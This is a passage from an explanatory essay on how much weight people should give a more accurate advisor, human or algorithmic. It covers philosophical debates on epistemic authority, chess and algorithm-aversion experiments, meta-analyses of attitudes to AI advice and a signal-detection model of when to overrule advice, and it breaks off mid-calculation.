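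The conclusion doesn't depend much on whether the person and the advisor make errors independently. The advisor is wrong on 5% of questions. If the person gets all of these right, the advisor is right in about 86% of disagreements, the lowest rate possible with these accuracies. If the person also gets all of them wrong, every disagreement is the person's mistake, so the advisor is right in 100% of them.

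Extra information about the particular question can change whether the person should defer, though. Suppose the person gets one type of question right 99% of the time and the advisor gets it right 95% of the time. When they disagree on one of these questions, the advisor is right only 16% of the time. Overruling a generally better advisor can therefore improve accuracy, provided the person can identify such questions accurately enough.

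### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers have asked what should happen to a person's own reasons once a better-placed source has given its view. Linda Zagzebski's answer, which she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, is that the source's view should replace them. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, summarises the position, which philosophers call preemption. If an authority believes something, that fact is a reason to believe it too, and it takes the place of the person's other reasons instead of joining them. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief.)

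The person still has the replaced reasons in mind but stops counting them, much as a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the risk of a fine against being in a hurry. The person's reason to adopt the authority's belief also doesn't depend on what that belief is. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had equal reason to believe that, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

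Zagzebski holds that someone is an authority for a person if that person conscientiously judges that adopting the authority's belief is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out themselves. She also accepts the justification that the adopted belief is more likely to survive the person's own careful reflection.

The best-known argument for this view is Raz's track-record argument, which Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes before criticising it. It runs roughly as follows:

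1. In some range of cases, the authority is right more often than the person.
2. A person who merely gives the authority's view extra weight will still contradict it in some of those cases.
3. Where the person goes along with the authority, their error rate falls to the authority's. Where they contradict it, their error rate stays as high as before.
4. So the person can match the authority only by letting its view replace their own every time.

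The person who switched on a random half of the disagreements illustrates the argument well, but the third premise holds only if, as Raz assumes, the person has no other relevant information. Someone who contradicts the authority only on questions they are unusually good at may have a low error rate on those. The argument is also about choices between separate options. For estimates, the site manager did better by combining their own estimate with the model's when the errors were independent, with a typical error of 4.85 days against the model's 5. That gain is tiny, so Raz's advice is still a good approximation when the gap in skill is large.

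In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Arnon Keren (2014) accepts that authorities give reasons that replace a person's other reasons, but rejects Zagzebski's justification for this. An investor can only sell a share or keep it, whereas someone considering a claim can believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. Keren argues that suspending judgement in some disagreements with an expert is better than always believing the expert, because it avoids the worst outcome, a false belief.

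Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so the person should follow the authority both in believing and in suspending judgement. This works if the two are equally averse to false beliefs. Zagzebski accepts that someone who minds falsehood more than most people may reasonably suspend judgement more often.

### Adding the advice to one's own reasons

Lackey and others argue that a person should treat an expert's word as evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, and weigh it with everything else they know. Jurors do this when they hear experts from both sides and reach a verdict on all the evidence. They would have little to do if an expert's word settled the matter.

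Lackey presses the case of an expert who says something outrageous. Suppose a churchgoer regards their pastor as an authority on morality, and the pastor announces that women are morally inferior to men. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If the pastor's view replaces all the churchgoer's reasons on the question, none of those reasons can count against it.
2. To reject the claim rationally, the churchgoer has to count such reasons against it.
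3. It is rational to reject the claim.
4. So the pastor's view doesn't replace all the churchgoer's reasons.

Zagzebski anticipated this kind of objection with the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient is more confident that the advice is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide to health, so they can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Replacement would still be the right response to anyone who remained an authority.

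Lackey answers that the patient has just weighed the doctor's claim against their own knowledge, which the theory was supposed to rule out. The safeguard also won't work in a closed community whose members have learned to find its leaders' claims reasonable. They would still regard the leaders as authorities, and on Zagzebski's view their belief would be rational.

Lackey also challenges the track-record argument directly. Even if a track record shows that a person should always adopt the authority's answer, it doesn't show that they should discard their own reasons. They could keep counting those reasons while giving the authority's view enough weight to always outweigh them, and they would be right exactly as often.

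She also suggests that some policies beat always following the authority, such as following it except when one is certain that it is wrong, or except when one knows it is. An exception for knowledge would never do harm, but nobody can apply it reliably, because people who are mistaken often think they know. An exception for certainty helps only if people who feel certain are right more often than the authority is in the same cases.

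Replacement has drawbacks beyond its effect on accuracy on the question at hand. Lackey points out that a person who stops considering other evidence has nothing to fall back on if the authority turns out to be a fraud. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, objects that a belief is unjustified if the person has good reasons for it but doesn't use them. Zagzebski reports that Trent Dougherty, another critic, thinks people may be unable to set their reasons aside at will, and she agrees that the psychology needs closer study.

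### A narrower kind of replacement

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends replacement with an argument that doesn't rely on track records. Suppose a pupil called Sara learns that, according to Einstein, two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein had everyday experience too and has already taken it into account, with far better skills than hers. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the best assessment of it. The argument has two premises:

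1. If a layperson adds evidence that the expert has already considered to the expert's judgement, the result will differ from that judgement.
2. A result that differs from the expert's for this reason is most likely irrational.

Adding such evidence will therefore most likely lead the layperson to an irrational judgement. Grundmann's argument applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that they have relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the expert's own field, or that the evidence allows several equally rational answers.

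In the formula for estimates, a judge who has only evidence the advisor has already used, and adds only mistakes to it, is like the site manager with a correlation of 0.25, for whom the best weight on the advice was exactly 1. If the manager had separate information about the project, their errors would be less closely related to the advisor's, and some of their own estimate would be worth keeping. So whether judges are most accurate when they replace their own estimate with the advisor's depends on whether they have anything to add, which can change from one case to the next.

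Grundmann agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply about the 4,000 pills fails. He compares the case to seeing a red object and then learning that it is under a red light. Looking again and finding the object very red is no reason to doubt that the light is red. Likewise, reasons that the expert's word has cancelled can't be used to show that the expert is wrong.

His alternative is that an expert's word should replace only our reasons from within the expert's field. The patient can still reason that they would have heard of people taking 4,000 pills an hour if doctors really prescribed it, which suggests that other doctors disagree. A layperson can also reject a forecast of raining potatoes because it conflicts with ordinary physics, or a biologist's theory because it contradicts itself. If five friends share a bill of €242 and one who is good at arithmetic says that each owes €450, the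 others can reject the answer because a share can't be larger than the whole bill.

Grundmann finds grounds of this sort in six of his eight examples. The exceptions are the doctor and the pastor, if the listener lives in an isolated community and can't learn what other experts think. In those cases, he accepts that believing the outrageous claim could be rational. Critics will see this as a good reason to reject the theory.

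Grundmann's defence is that laypeople's sense of what is outrageous is a poor guide to judging expert claims. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet about 85% of people stay put because the odds seem equal to them. Someone who rejected every expert claim that felt obviously false would reject this correct one too. This is a strong argument against trusting the feeling alone, but it doesn't show that the person should ignore a good reason behind it. *Expertise and Authority*, a 2019 article, also defends a version of the authority view against Lackey.

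### Knowing more facts and reasoning better from them

How a judge should treat their own evidence also depends on why the expert is better. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall distinguishes a "database expert", who deserves deference for knowing more facts, from an "analyst expert", who deserves it for reasoning better from the facts.

A friend who has just checked the train timetable is a database expert on departures, even if their general judgement is no better than anyone else's. Once they share the timetable, there is no further reason to defer to them. A statistician is an analyst expert on what a set of test results implies. A client who has the same results is still not the statistician's equal, because the client may draw the wrong conclusion from them.

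A judge sometimes knows something that an expert analyst doesn't. Suppose a client knows that one of the test machines behind a statistician's answer was faulty. The client should no longer adopt that answer, but shouldn't adjust it by guesswork either, since the statistician is better at reasoning from evidence. The client should mention the faulty machine and ask for a new answer. If that isn't possible, for example because the advisor is a program that accepts only certain inputs, the judge has to make the adjustment alone and may get it wrong.

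Most experts have better evidence than laypeople and also reason better from it. Grundmann relies on this in the case of Einstein, who has seen all of Sara's evidence and reasons from it better than she can. If an expert reasons superbly but hasn't seen the layperson's evidence, the case for replacement is much weaker.

### Whether AI systems can be authorities

Both sides' accounts can apply to advisors that aren't people. Zagzebski accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority for a driver, because the driver does better by following it. But she considers this a weaker kind of authority than a person's, since there is no relationship of trust between the driver and the system.

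In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) draws on work by Rico Hauswald to argue that some AI systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because of their superior reliability, even if they have no beliefs and don't intend to communicate. Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs, but Lange thinks the usefulness of these systems counts against that requirement.

However, Lange rejects replacement when the advisor is an AI system, and argues that the usual objections to it are stronger in that case. Users who repeatedly see a system succeed may assume it has already considered whatever they know. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves, which can warn a listener that something is wrong, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs. This is truer of a program that only labels images than of a chatbot, which can express doubt and explain its answer. But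 the quiz players described earlier got little help from AI systems' stated confidence, so such signals aren't necessarily useful.

Lange's alternative treats the AI's answer as a weighty reason among others. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
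- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In practice this is close to Grundmann's position, although Lange presents it as a rival to replacement. Both let a user appeal to evidence that the authority hasn't seen or to other experts' disagreement. Suppose a doctor examines the same scan as a well-validated AI system, has no further information and reads it differently. Unless the doctor is about as reliable as the system, none of the four exceptions applies and the doctor should defer under the rule. The two views would then differ only over whether the doctor's own reading still carries any weight once it has been overruled.

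Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the standard, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. A more capable system doesn't automatically meet the last two requirements. Lange's closest examples are medical imaging systems that have a narrow task, have passed rigorous clinical testing and give doctors a way to question odd results.

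## How far people move toward a better advisor

Judges in experiments usually give a clearly better advisor less than the calculated optimal weight. They give more weight to advisors they expect to be good, but the increase is far too small. They can give a machine advisor more or less weight than a person, depending largely on what they have seen it do.

### Average weights of advice

Across 129 samples with 17,296 participants, the mean weight of advice is 0.39. The weight depends on the quality of advice people expect. They give about 0.32 to advisors they expect to be poor, 0.37 to advisors they know little about, such as "another participant", and 0.48 to experts and others they expect to be good. The last figure is close to equal weighting, which would be appropriate for an advisor who is only as accurate as the person being advised.

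Even 0.48 may be too high, because some judges move away from the advice and researchers usually record this as 0 instead of a negative weight. Experiments that find low weights may also be less likely to be published. Correcting for this lowers the figure for good advisors to 0.41, although a second test found no clear sign of missing studies in that group.

In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgement task and then offered them advice. They took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, and the amount rose with the gap. But Yaniv reports that people moved only about 20–30% of the way toward the advice.

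Accuracy wasn't the judges' only concern. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility for possible mistakes.

Participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* distinguished good advice from poor advice but discounted both. An advisor could also lose a good reputation with them more easily than gain one. Even for an excellent advisor, a few visible errors can therefore outweigh a much longer run of good answers.

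To see which individual responses produce such averages, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues sorted over 100,000 observations from 49 studies by whether people ignored the advice, adopted it outright or compromised (*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*). Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people ignored advice more often than they compromised. People adopted the advice outright relatively rarely, although doing so is close to the best policy when the advisor is far better.

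### When discounting costs the most

People lose little accuracy by discounting an equal's advice. In Yaniv's first experiment on historical dates, students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, while the best weight, calculated in hindsight, averaged 0.44. Adding 0.17 to their weight on every question would have reduced their errors by only about 3–6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from giving the advice some weight.

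Giving the advisor too little weight adds much more error when the advisor is far better. The site manager's errors are four times as large as the model's, so if the manager gave the model a weight of 0.27, the manager's estimates would typically be off by 14.7 days. Raising the weight to 0.44 would reduce this to 11.4 days, a 22% improvement.

People may also give advice the least weight when they need it most. In a second experiment, Yaniv showed 48 students advice that was near their own estimate, at a middling distance or far away (24, 50 or 94 years on average). The more knowledgeable half gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate (0.33, 0.27 and 0.17). The less knowledgeable half showed no such decline (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49).

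When the judge and advisor are equally accurate, some suspicion of surprising advice makes sense because the advisor may have made the large mistake. When the advisor is clearly better, a large disagreement usually means the judge is wrong. In the building example, the average squared gap between the manager's and the model's estimates is 425, and 400 of that comes from the manager's errors. A manager who trusts the model only when its answer seems reasonable would therefore tend to reject its most useful corrections.

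### Tournament players and a chess master

Chess players have official ratings, so they usually know who is better. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, used chess to test whether people follow an advisor whose superiority is hard to dispute. In summer 2023 they recruited 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon.

Each player assessed 20 positions from real chess games. Chess players often measure a lead in pawns, the least valuable piece. For each position, the players chose one of four answers: White ahead by 0.7 pawns, White ahead by 2.4, Black ahead by 0.7, or Black ahead by 2.4. A lead of 0.7 pawns gives roughly a 60% chance of winning, and a lead of 2.4 gives roughly 80%. The correct answers came from analysis by chess programs.

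The players had eight minutes to assess ten positions. They then saw an advisor's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to revise their own. They repeated this with ten new positions and a different advisor. The researchers picked one of each player's 40 answers at random and gave the player a $10 voucher if it was correct.

One advisor was an International Master, the second-highest title in chess, with a rating of 2,335. The participants who had ratings averaged 1,490, and none was rated as high as the master. A player with a lead of just 100 points can expect to win about five games in eight. The master was right on 75% of the positions. The other advisor, a casual player with no rating, was right on 15%, which is worse than random guessing. Just over half of the participants knew which advisor they had each time, while the others knew only that the two were equally likely.

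The master's advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points in both groups, from 41.2% to 50.8% among the higher-rated half of the players and from 32.9% to 42.5% among the lower-rated half. If they had followed the advice whenever the advisor was more accurate than they were on average, the higher-rated players would have gained a further 22.0 points and the lower-rated players a further 30.0. The higher-rated players therefore got about 30% of the available improvement, and the lower-rated players about 24%.

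Uncertainty about the advisor explains little of this. Players who knew the master's rating still fell short by 21.1 and 27.7 points. The next table shows how they responded when the advisor's answer differed from theirs.

| Advisor | Players | Kept their own answer | Adopted the advisor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be the master | Higher-rated | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Known to be the master | Lower-rated | 46.8% | 39.2% |
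| Unknown | Higher-rated | 79.7% | 15.3% |
| Unknown | Lower-rated | 64.3% | 27.3% |
| Known to be the casual player | Higher-rated | 83.9% | 9.5% |
| Known to be the casual player | Lower-rated | 78.8% | 14.0% |

The players responded to the rating, adopting the master's answers about three to four times as often as the casual player's. But they kept their own answer in about half of their disagreements with the master, although he was far more likely to be right. If his errors were independent of theirs, he would be right about four times as often as a higher-rated player when the two disagreed, and about six times as often as a lower-rated one.

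Lower-rated players were slightly less stubborn than higher-rated ones when they knew the advice came from the master. They still lost more, because they disagreed with him more often (on 67% of positions versus 58%) and were wrong more often. In 12% of disagreements, they moved closer to his answer without adopting it, although they earned nothing for a near miss.

The researchers found no evidence that chess players could tell good advice from bad when they didn't know who the advisor was. That fits the quiz tournaments, where the quality of an explanation was only weakly related to how persuasive it was, although the chess players saw only answers, without explanations.

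Bouacida and colleagues set out to learn whether good advice narrows the gap between stronger and weaker players. They found no significant evidence that it did, but their sample was large enough to detect only a fairly big effect. They planned the analysis of missed gains after seeing how rarely players took the advice, so the exact sizes of those missed gains are less reliable than the rates at which players kept their own answers.

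The experiment doesn't show why players kept their answers. They may have been overconfident, valued making the decision themselves, or been reluctant to change an answer they had already worked out and written down. They knew the master's rating, but nobody told them that he was right 75% of the time or how often they were right themselves. Some may have understood that he was a better player without realising how much better he was at this task.

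### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In an early experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants gave their own forecasts about double the weight of a statistical forecast, according to Yaniv. That is within the usual range for human advisors, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that people find it easier to defer to a machine, which has no status to protect and no interest in winning an argument.

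*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that experience with an algorithm can make people less willing to use it. In the first study, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. For each of several past business students, they received eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

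The researchers divided participants into four groups:

- One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were.
- Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and how accurate those were.
- A third made forecasts and saw both their own results and the model's.
- The control group skipped the practice.

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and they earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

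The model was off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's results, including those who saw it outperform them, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen its results.

The model had a larger advantage in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, in which participants used facts such as population to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both human and model results saw the model do better. Among those people, the effect was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

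The drop in use was modest in the one case reported with exact shares. Among people in the largest study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Most of those who had seen the results still chose the better source, so "aversion" is a strong word for this drop.

The researchers attribute the effect to a double standard. In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in the model at about 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.6 for those who had. Seeing their own larger errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

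However, people may apply part of this double standard to other people as well as to models. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model and another participant. Seeing the other participant's results lowered confidence in that participant from 3.11 to 2.79, while seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model from 3.30 to 2.86. People still reacted more strongly to the model's mistakes, even though the other participant's were larger, but the difference was smaller than when they compared the model with themselves.

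Some loss of confidence was also justified, because people's initial expectations were far too high. In the largest study, participants with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and the participants got 2. People who had seen the model's results lowered their estimate for it to about 15, which was still too high. Their mistake was choosing an even less accurate source instead. Most people who were equally confident in both sources chose the human.

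Participants in these studies had to rely entirely on one source, so their choices don't show how much weight they would have given the advice. On the admissions task, the human errors were only 15–29% larger than the model's, so combining the two might have been more accurate than using either alone. Assuming independent errors, the best weight on the model was about 0.6. The airline model, with a best weight of about 0.8, is a better example of a clearly superior advisor. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that letting people slightly adjust a model's forecasts can make them more willing to use it.

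### Why unpredictable tasks favour people

People seem especially reluctant to rely on algorithms when nobody can predict the outcome well. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, a 2020 paper by Dietvorst and Bharti, reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They explain the reluctance with their finding that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. An increase in error from zero to five feels like a bigger loss than an increase from 50 to 55.

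People with diminishing sensitivity to error, who mind each additional unit of error less than the one before, may prefer an erratic forecaster to a consistent one. Suppose a model is always off by 9 units, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 25 the other half. The model is better on average, with an error of 9 against the person's 12.5. But if, for example, an error bothers people in proportion to its square root, the model's errors count as 3 and the person's as only 2.5 on average, so the person seems the better choice.

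A good model is often nearly perfect on a predictable task, so people have little reason to risk relying on a human. On an unpredictable task, even the best possible model will usually miss by a noticeable amount, while human forecasts vary more and are sometimes very close. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes the result as a willingness to take risks in pursuit of exceptional accuracy. People accept a higher chance of very bad forecasts in return for a higher chance of very good ones.

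Preferring a forecaster who is sometimes perfect to one who is always slightly wrong can be rational, for example when a prize goes only to whoever names the exact number. But the same preference would hurt someone planning hospital beds or building schedules, because large errors there usually do disproportionate harm.

The desire for a perfect forecast does not explain all of the earlier results. Participants in the 2015 airline study thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, whether or not they had seen its errors. If they had simply wanted the best chance of a perfect forecast, they should have chosen the model.

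Another of Dietvorst's studies suggests an additional possible explanation. Chicago Booth reports that some participants who believed an algorithm would forecast better than a human still stuck with human forecasting once they learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. Dietvorst concludes that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough to replace it. They would do better to ask whether it is more accurate than the human.

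### When people give algorithms more weight

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reported an apparently opposite result. They gave people the same advice but varied whether it supposedly came from an algorithm or from other people. The tasks included estimating from a picture and forecasting how popular songs would become. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, whether they saw the two kinds of advice separately or together.

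People's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. It was also weaker among professionals who regularly made forecasts. They relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Experts often have good reason to give advice less weight, since their own estimates are better and they may know things the advisor doesn't. But the professionals' loss of accuracy shows that they gave the advice too little weight, because their knowledge helped less on these tasks than they thought.

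People show algorithm appreciation when they give the same advice more weight if it is labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. They can do this and still defer too little. For example, someone who gives the advice a weight of 0.45 when it is attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it is attributed to a person shows algorithm appreciation, but still gives the algorithm far too little weight if its errors are half the size of their own.

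### Why aversion and appreciation can both occur

Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had a general idea of what algorithms can do but had not seen the one in the experiment fail. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, by contrast, people became averse to a model after seeing it make mistakes.

Dietvorst and colleagues' data support this explanation. In the largest airline study, people with no practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.75 and in themselves at 2.92, so they already believed the model was better. People who had seen only the model's results still had more confidence in the model, but the gap was smaller (3.34 to 2.83). On the admissions task, where the model's real advantage was smaller, people with no practice also had more confidence in the model (3.04 to 2.70), but those who had seen only its results had slightly more confidence in themselves (2.60 to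 2.49).

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that people favored the algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were likewise less willing to bet on the model over their own forecasts than over another participant's, though this comparison is less reliable because it is between separate experiments. Seeing the model's errors reduced its use with either alternative, so the choice of alternative can't explain the whole difference.

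The two teams also measured different responses. In Logg and colleagues' study, people could give the algorithm's estimate a little more weight and still make the final decision. In Dietvorst and colleagues' study, people who chose the model had to give up their own forecasts for all the paid rounds. Someone willing to move 40% of the way toward a model's answer might still refuse to hand over the decision entirely.

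People should therefore be most willing to follow an algorithm when it is new to them and the alternative is a stranger's opinion. Professionals who use a forecasting tool every day are in nearly the opposite position, because they see its mistakes and the alternative is their own trained judgement. Neither set of experiments can show how people respond after months of use. In fifteen practice cases, people see many errors but have little chance to learn how much better the tool is in the long run.

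### What the 2025 meta-analyses found

Hundreds of experiments have compared how people respond to AI and to humans. In 2025, two large meta-analyses examined why the results differ so much. Both report their findings as Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses, measured in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Positive values mean that people favoured AI over humans, and negative values mean the opposite.

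Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They predicted that people would favour AI over a human only if it seemed more capable and the task seemed not to need personalization, meaning attention to a person's individual circumstances. The results fit this prediction, as people on average favoured AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

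The supplement to the paper gives averages for all four combinations after removing eight outliers.

| AI seems | Need for personalization | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| More capable | Low | 0.27 |
| More capable | High | −0.43 |
| Less capable | High | −0.36 |
| Less capable | Low | −0.47 |

The second row matters most for someone with a clearly superior advisor. People can accept that an AI is more capable and still prefer a human if they think the task requires personal attention. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection and sorting large datasets, but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. People who prefer a human aren't necessarily misjudging accuracy. A job applicant, for example, may reasonably care about how an employer treats them as well as whether the decision is correct.

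The effects also vary widely around these averages. For the favourable combination in the first row, Qin and colleagues estimate that about 80% of new studies would find a d between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a mild preference for humans even on impersonal tasks for which AI seemed more capable. The included articles date from 2000 to 2022, so the analysis provides little evidence about people who now use chatbots every day.

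*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.21). That preference has shrunk, and in the most recent years it was close to zero, particularly when researchers asked about competence or performance. It was also smaller in more realistic experiments, which suggests that artificial scenarios had exaggerated people's resistance. Responses to AI were more negative in areas such as transport and public safety than in business.

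A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), combined 287 results from 136 studies and also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. However, the three reviews draw on some of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were entirely separate.

Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other AI with a physical form, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for software. The second finding covers only situations in which people favoured AI, which may explain part of the difference.

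The falling average is good evidence that a general dislike of AI poorly explains how people behave today, but much weaker evidence that they now defer to better advisors by the right amount. Many of the studies Qin and colleagues included are about whether readers believe news written by a computer, whether job applicants consider automated interviews fair, how diners react to AI in luxury restaurants, and similar topics. Participants in these studies often had no advice to follow and no correct answer to reach.

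### What people say and what they do

Qin and colleagues found that people's attitudes toward AI were more favourable than their behaviour toward it. Surveys may therefore overstate how readily people will follow an algorithm, at least on the impersonal tasks where they say they prefer one.

The word "behaviour" can also mislead, because Li and colleagues count both the intention to use AI and its first use as behavioural acceptance. A doctor who agrees to install a diagnostic program has accepted it in this sense, but may then ignore most of its advice. Deciding to consult an advisor is separate from changing an answer because of its advice, and weight of advice and switching rates measure only the change.

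In the Lebanese chess experiment, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players who valued control more were more likely to keep their own answers in that second decision. They measured how much players liked to be in control with a standard questionnaire, and allowed for differences between players and positions. Reluctance to give up control may still explain some of the players' stubbornness, but a general questionnaire didn't identify who would be stubborn.

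In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, seeing the model perform made people less likely to bet on it, and their lower confidence in the model explained only part of that drop. If two people rated their confidence in the model equally, the one who had seen it make mistakes would still be less likely to rely on it.

A stated preference also doesn't show which answers a person would accept. Two people who say they trust a program more than a colleague would get the same score on a survey. Yet one might follow the program on every question, including those it gets wrong, while the other might follow it only when it confirms what they already believed, and so gain almost nothing from it.

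## Deciding when to overrule a better advisor

An override is a final decision that goes against the advice. In the earlier example, where a person is right 70% of the time and an advisor 95% of the time, the advisor was right in 89% of their disagreements. An override needs a reason strong enough to outweigh those odds.

### Broken-leg cases

Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction, even if the formula is almost always right about him, because it has no input for broken legs.

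Psychologists call any decisive fact that the advisor lacks a "broken leg". Most reasons for overriding are much weaker than the one in Meehl's example. In the disagreements described above, the odds are about 8 to 1 in the advisor's favour. If a new fact is twice as common when the advisor is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to about 4 to 1, and the advisor is still right 80% of the time. The person should override only if the fact is more than eight times as common when the advisor is wrong. A broken leg easily passes this test, because hardly anyone goes to the cinema on the day they break one, but an impression that the man looked tired does not.

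Feeling certain is not by itself a good reason to overrule a better advisor. In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI system's estimate of the probability. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Participants also gave the AI's estimates too little weight, which the researchers attributed almost entirely to overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI.

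### Questions to ask before overriding

To judge whether they know something the advisor doesn't, a person has to know what the advisor has already taken into account. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city, who decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Each judge gets a report with an algorithm's recommendation and the facts behind it, such as the number of previous arrests. The report also contains facts that the algorithm ignores, such as whether the defendant is homeless.

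In one of these reports, an official recommended overriding the algorithm partly because the defendant was already on pretrial release for similar charges. But the algorithm already factors in pretrial release, so at most the similarity of the charges was new information. A judge who treated the whole point as new would count the pretrial release twice, which is the mistake Grundmann warns about.

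*Is this case unlike those the advisor was tested on?* The city tested its algorithm on defendants who had been released, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the kind of defendant judges usually detain. But unusual cases are often hard for people too. An unfamiliar case justifies an override only if the advisor is less accurate than the person on such cases. If both are guessing, it makes more sense to look for more information.

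*Have my past overrides improved my accuracy?* On yes-or-no questions, overriding has improved a person's accuracy if more than half of their overrides were right. A person can check this by keeping a log of their overrides, but a short log is weak evidence. Someone whose overrides were no better than coin flips would get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time.

A log will also miss some mistaken overrides, such as detaining a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge sees only the releases that went wrong, and may conclude that being stricter than the algorithm always works.

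### How well a person must tell good advice from bad

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyse overrides with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists also use to study how people hear a faint sound in noise. Here the "signal" is correct advice, and the person has to distinguish it from wrong advice. The model uses four quantities:

- h is the person's accuracy without advice.
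- a is the advisor's accuracy.
- HR, the hit rate, is the share of correct advice that the person accepts when it contradicts their own answer.
- FAR, the false alarm rate, is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts when it contradicts their own answer.

The model assumes that the person and the advisor make errors independently, and that the person never changes an answer the advisor agrees with. Their accuracy with advice is then

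ha + h(1 − a)(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)a × HR

The first term covers questions that the person and the advisor both get right. The second covers those where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers those where the person is wrong and accepts correct advice.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and their advisor is right 95% of the time. Also suppose the person accepts 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice, the average rates in Berger and colleagues' data.

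| Before the final decision | Share of questions | Final answer right | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.5% | 100% | 66.5% |
| Only the person right | 3.5% | 80% | 2.8% |
| Only the advisor right | 28.5% | 34% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 79.0% |

The advice raises the person's accuracy from 70% to 79%, but they would be right 95% of the time if they always followed it.

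Now suppose the person could spot and reject every wrong answer. Compared with always following the advisor, they would gain 3.5 percentage points. They would lose that gain again if they rejected too much correct advice, which is available on 28.5% of questions. The two effects balance when

28.5 × (1 − HR) = 3.5

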